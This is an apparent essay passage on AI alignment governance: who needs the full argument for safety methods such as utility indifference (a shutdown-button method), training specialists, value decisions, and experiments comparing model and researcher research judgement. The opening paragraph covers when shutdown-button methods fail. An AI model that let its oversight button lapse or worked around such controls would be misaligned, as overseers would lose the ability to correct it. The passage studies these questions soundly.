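Most people who use a result need much less than the full argument. An engineer who implements utility indifference could skip the algebra, but should know that the method assumes button presses are independent of how well the work is going, and that the agent has no reason to keep its button working. From those two facts, the engineer can tell when the method will fail and what someone else must maintain.

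Some specialists still need the whole argument, because a list of assumptions may be incomplete. An AI that misses an assumption in its analysis will probably leave it off the list too. These specialists should include people outside the company that built the AI, since the company has a commercial interest in the answer. The specialists also need to see the evidence. METR's researchers saw much evidence that the public couldn't, so other experts can't check how they weighed it.

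A field also needs successors for the specialists who leave. These successors usually learn by doing research, which is the work that companies want to automate. Another reason to keep training them is that expertise seems to help people delegate work to AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 programming sessions and found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, though those people may have differed in other ways.

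Decisions about values involve many more people, because a specialist can't work out for other people what they care about. They don't have to master population ethics, but they need to see that a choice between two futures depends on whether adding lives barely worth living makes the world better, and they need time to think about that question. Anthropic says it would be good to have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that society and alignment research can keep up, though it wants other leading developers to do the same in a way everyone can verify.

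### What evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Leike's plan depends on alignment research being easier to judge than to produce, and a trial with planted mistakes could measure how much easier it is. Researchers can test the first few of Clymer's small steps, but they can't directly check the later ones, where the work is beyond them.

People can also measure whether AI's judgement about research is catching up with their own. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models to propose the next step, showing them only what came before. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 127 moments when the researcher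 had chosen well, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time. AI was already useful for catching people's mistakes, but it wasn't yet ready to replace their judgement. Newer models may do better, and repeating the test would show whether they do.

Much of the case for handing value questions to AI depends on whether there are moral truths, a question that neither experiments nor preferences can answer. People also disagree about values themselves. Two people might agree that an AI would get 95 of 100 important decisions right and that people would get 90 right. One might hand over the decisions to avoid five mistakes, while the other might accept the extra mistakes because they believe people should govern themselves. Better evidence about the AI wouldn't show that either was wrong.
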